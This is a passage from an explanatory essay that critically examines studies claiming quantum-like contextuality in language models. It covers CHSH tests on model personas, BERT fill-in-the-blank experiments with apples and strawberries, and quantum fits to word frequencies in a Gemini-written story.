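The four instances shared no information, so this design avoids the problem with the animal prompts, but it also means that the limit of 2 should hold. Each instance answers without knowing the other personas, so all four answers exist in every trial. S can't exceed 2 even by chance if the researchers compute all four correlations from the same trials, but it easily can if they use different trials for each. Suppose the true correlations are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which makes the true S exactly 2. With ten trials for each correlation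 and two independent words per trial, the measured S would have a standard deviation of about 0.4. The standard deviations reported for individual models range from 0.22 to 0.64.

The 2026 study also calculates its correlations with a density matrix, a tool from quantum mechanics. If that calculation gives something other than the average product of the answers, the limit of 2 doesn't apply to the result. Either way, values above 2 from separate programs running on ordinary computers are more likely to come from small samples or the calculation than from the models.

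Agostino and colleagues say that using quantum mathematics doesn't require quantum processes in the machine. They infer that no assignment of fixed meanings to a model's internal states can fully explain how it interprets text. But explanations of a model's internals don't need fixed meanings. For example, Steele and colleagues found a router that selects a different colour depending on the question.

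### An apple and a strawberry

Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, tested BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. They gave it sets of three texts like these, each on its own:

- There is an apple and a strawberry. The ___ is red and the same one is round.
- There is an apple and a strawberry. The ___ is round and the same one is sweet.
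- There is an apple and a strawberry. The ___ is sweet and the other one is red.

No single assignment of the properties to the fruits satisfies all three texts. If the red one is round and the round one is sweet, the red one must be sweet, which contradicts the third text. The researchers wrote this conflict into the texts with the words "same" and "other". BERT supplied only the probability of each fruit.

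Lo and colleagues generated about 52 million such sets from phrases in Simple English Wikipedia. Under a strict criterion that allows for changing marginal probabilities, 0.148% of the sets were contextual. A set met this criterion only if BERT gave each noun a probability between about 0.42 and 0.58 in all three texts, so the criterion selects cases where BERT gave the nouns nearly equal probabilities.

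By the standard of Contextuality-by-Default, 71.1% of the sets were contextual. For these texts, a set is contextual if the marginals, or average answers, shift by a total of less than 2 between texts. A set can meet this standard just because BERT gives the same word a high probability in all three texts. Suppose BERT gives "apple" a probability of 0.99 every time. The average answer for "red" is then 0.98 in the first text and −0.98 in the third, where the red one is "the other one". The averages for "round" and "sweet" don't change, so the total shift is 1.96 and the set counts as contextual.

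Lo and colleagues conclude that a variant of quantum contextuality occurs in language data and that quantum methods might help with language tasks. They leave open whether these methods have any advantage.

### Counting words

Aerts and colleagues also argue for quantum structure from word frequencies. They had Gemini write a Winnie-the-Pooh story of 2,861 words, ranked its words by frequency and treated each word's rank as an energy level. The Bose–Einstein distribution, a formula for the energies of certain quantum particles, fitted the counts much better than the classical formula did. For example, "the" occurred 98 times, while the quantum formula predicted 103 and the classical one 23.

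Sienicki points out that the quantum formula can closely resemble Zipf's law, in which a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The classical formula falls exponentially with rank, so it was never likely to fit word frequencies well. Aerts and colleagues respond in a later version that their formula also explains where real texts depart from Zipf's law. Sienicki recommends comparing the quantum formula with the standard formulas for word frequencies, because fitting better than a poor alternative doesn't show that words behave like quantum particles.

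### Contradictions that pass the test

A language model's answer to one question can depend on what else is in the prompt. Quantum mathematics can describe this dependence, and it would be useful if it predicted new answers better than ordinary models of context do.

The CHSH test can't show much more than that about language models. If one model sees both questions, a lookup table can produce any value of S up to 4. If separate copies on ordinary computers each see one question and can't communicate, we already know S won't exceed 2 except by chance.

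The test also doesn't detect contradictory beliefs. Suppose the two questions on one side are whether Canberra is the capital of Australia and whether Sydney is, and the two on the other side are whether Canberra is *not* the capital and whether Sydney is *not*. A model that sincerely answers yes to all four contradicts itself about both cities. Every product of its answers is 1, so S is 2, which is within the classical limit. The program whose answers are that horses whinny and cats meow scores 4, although it doesn't contradict itself.
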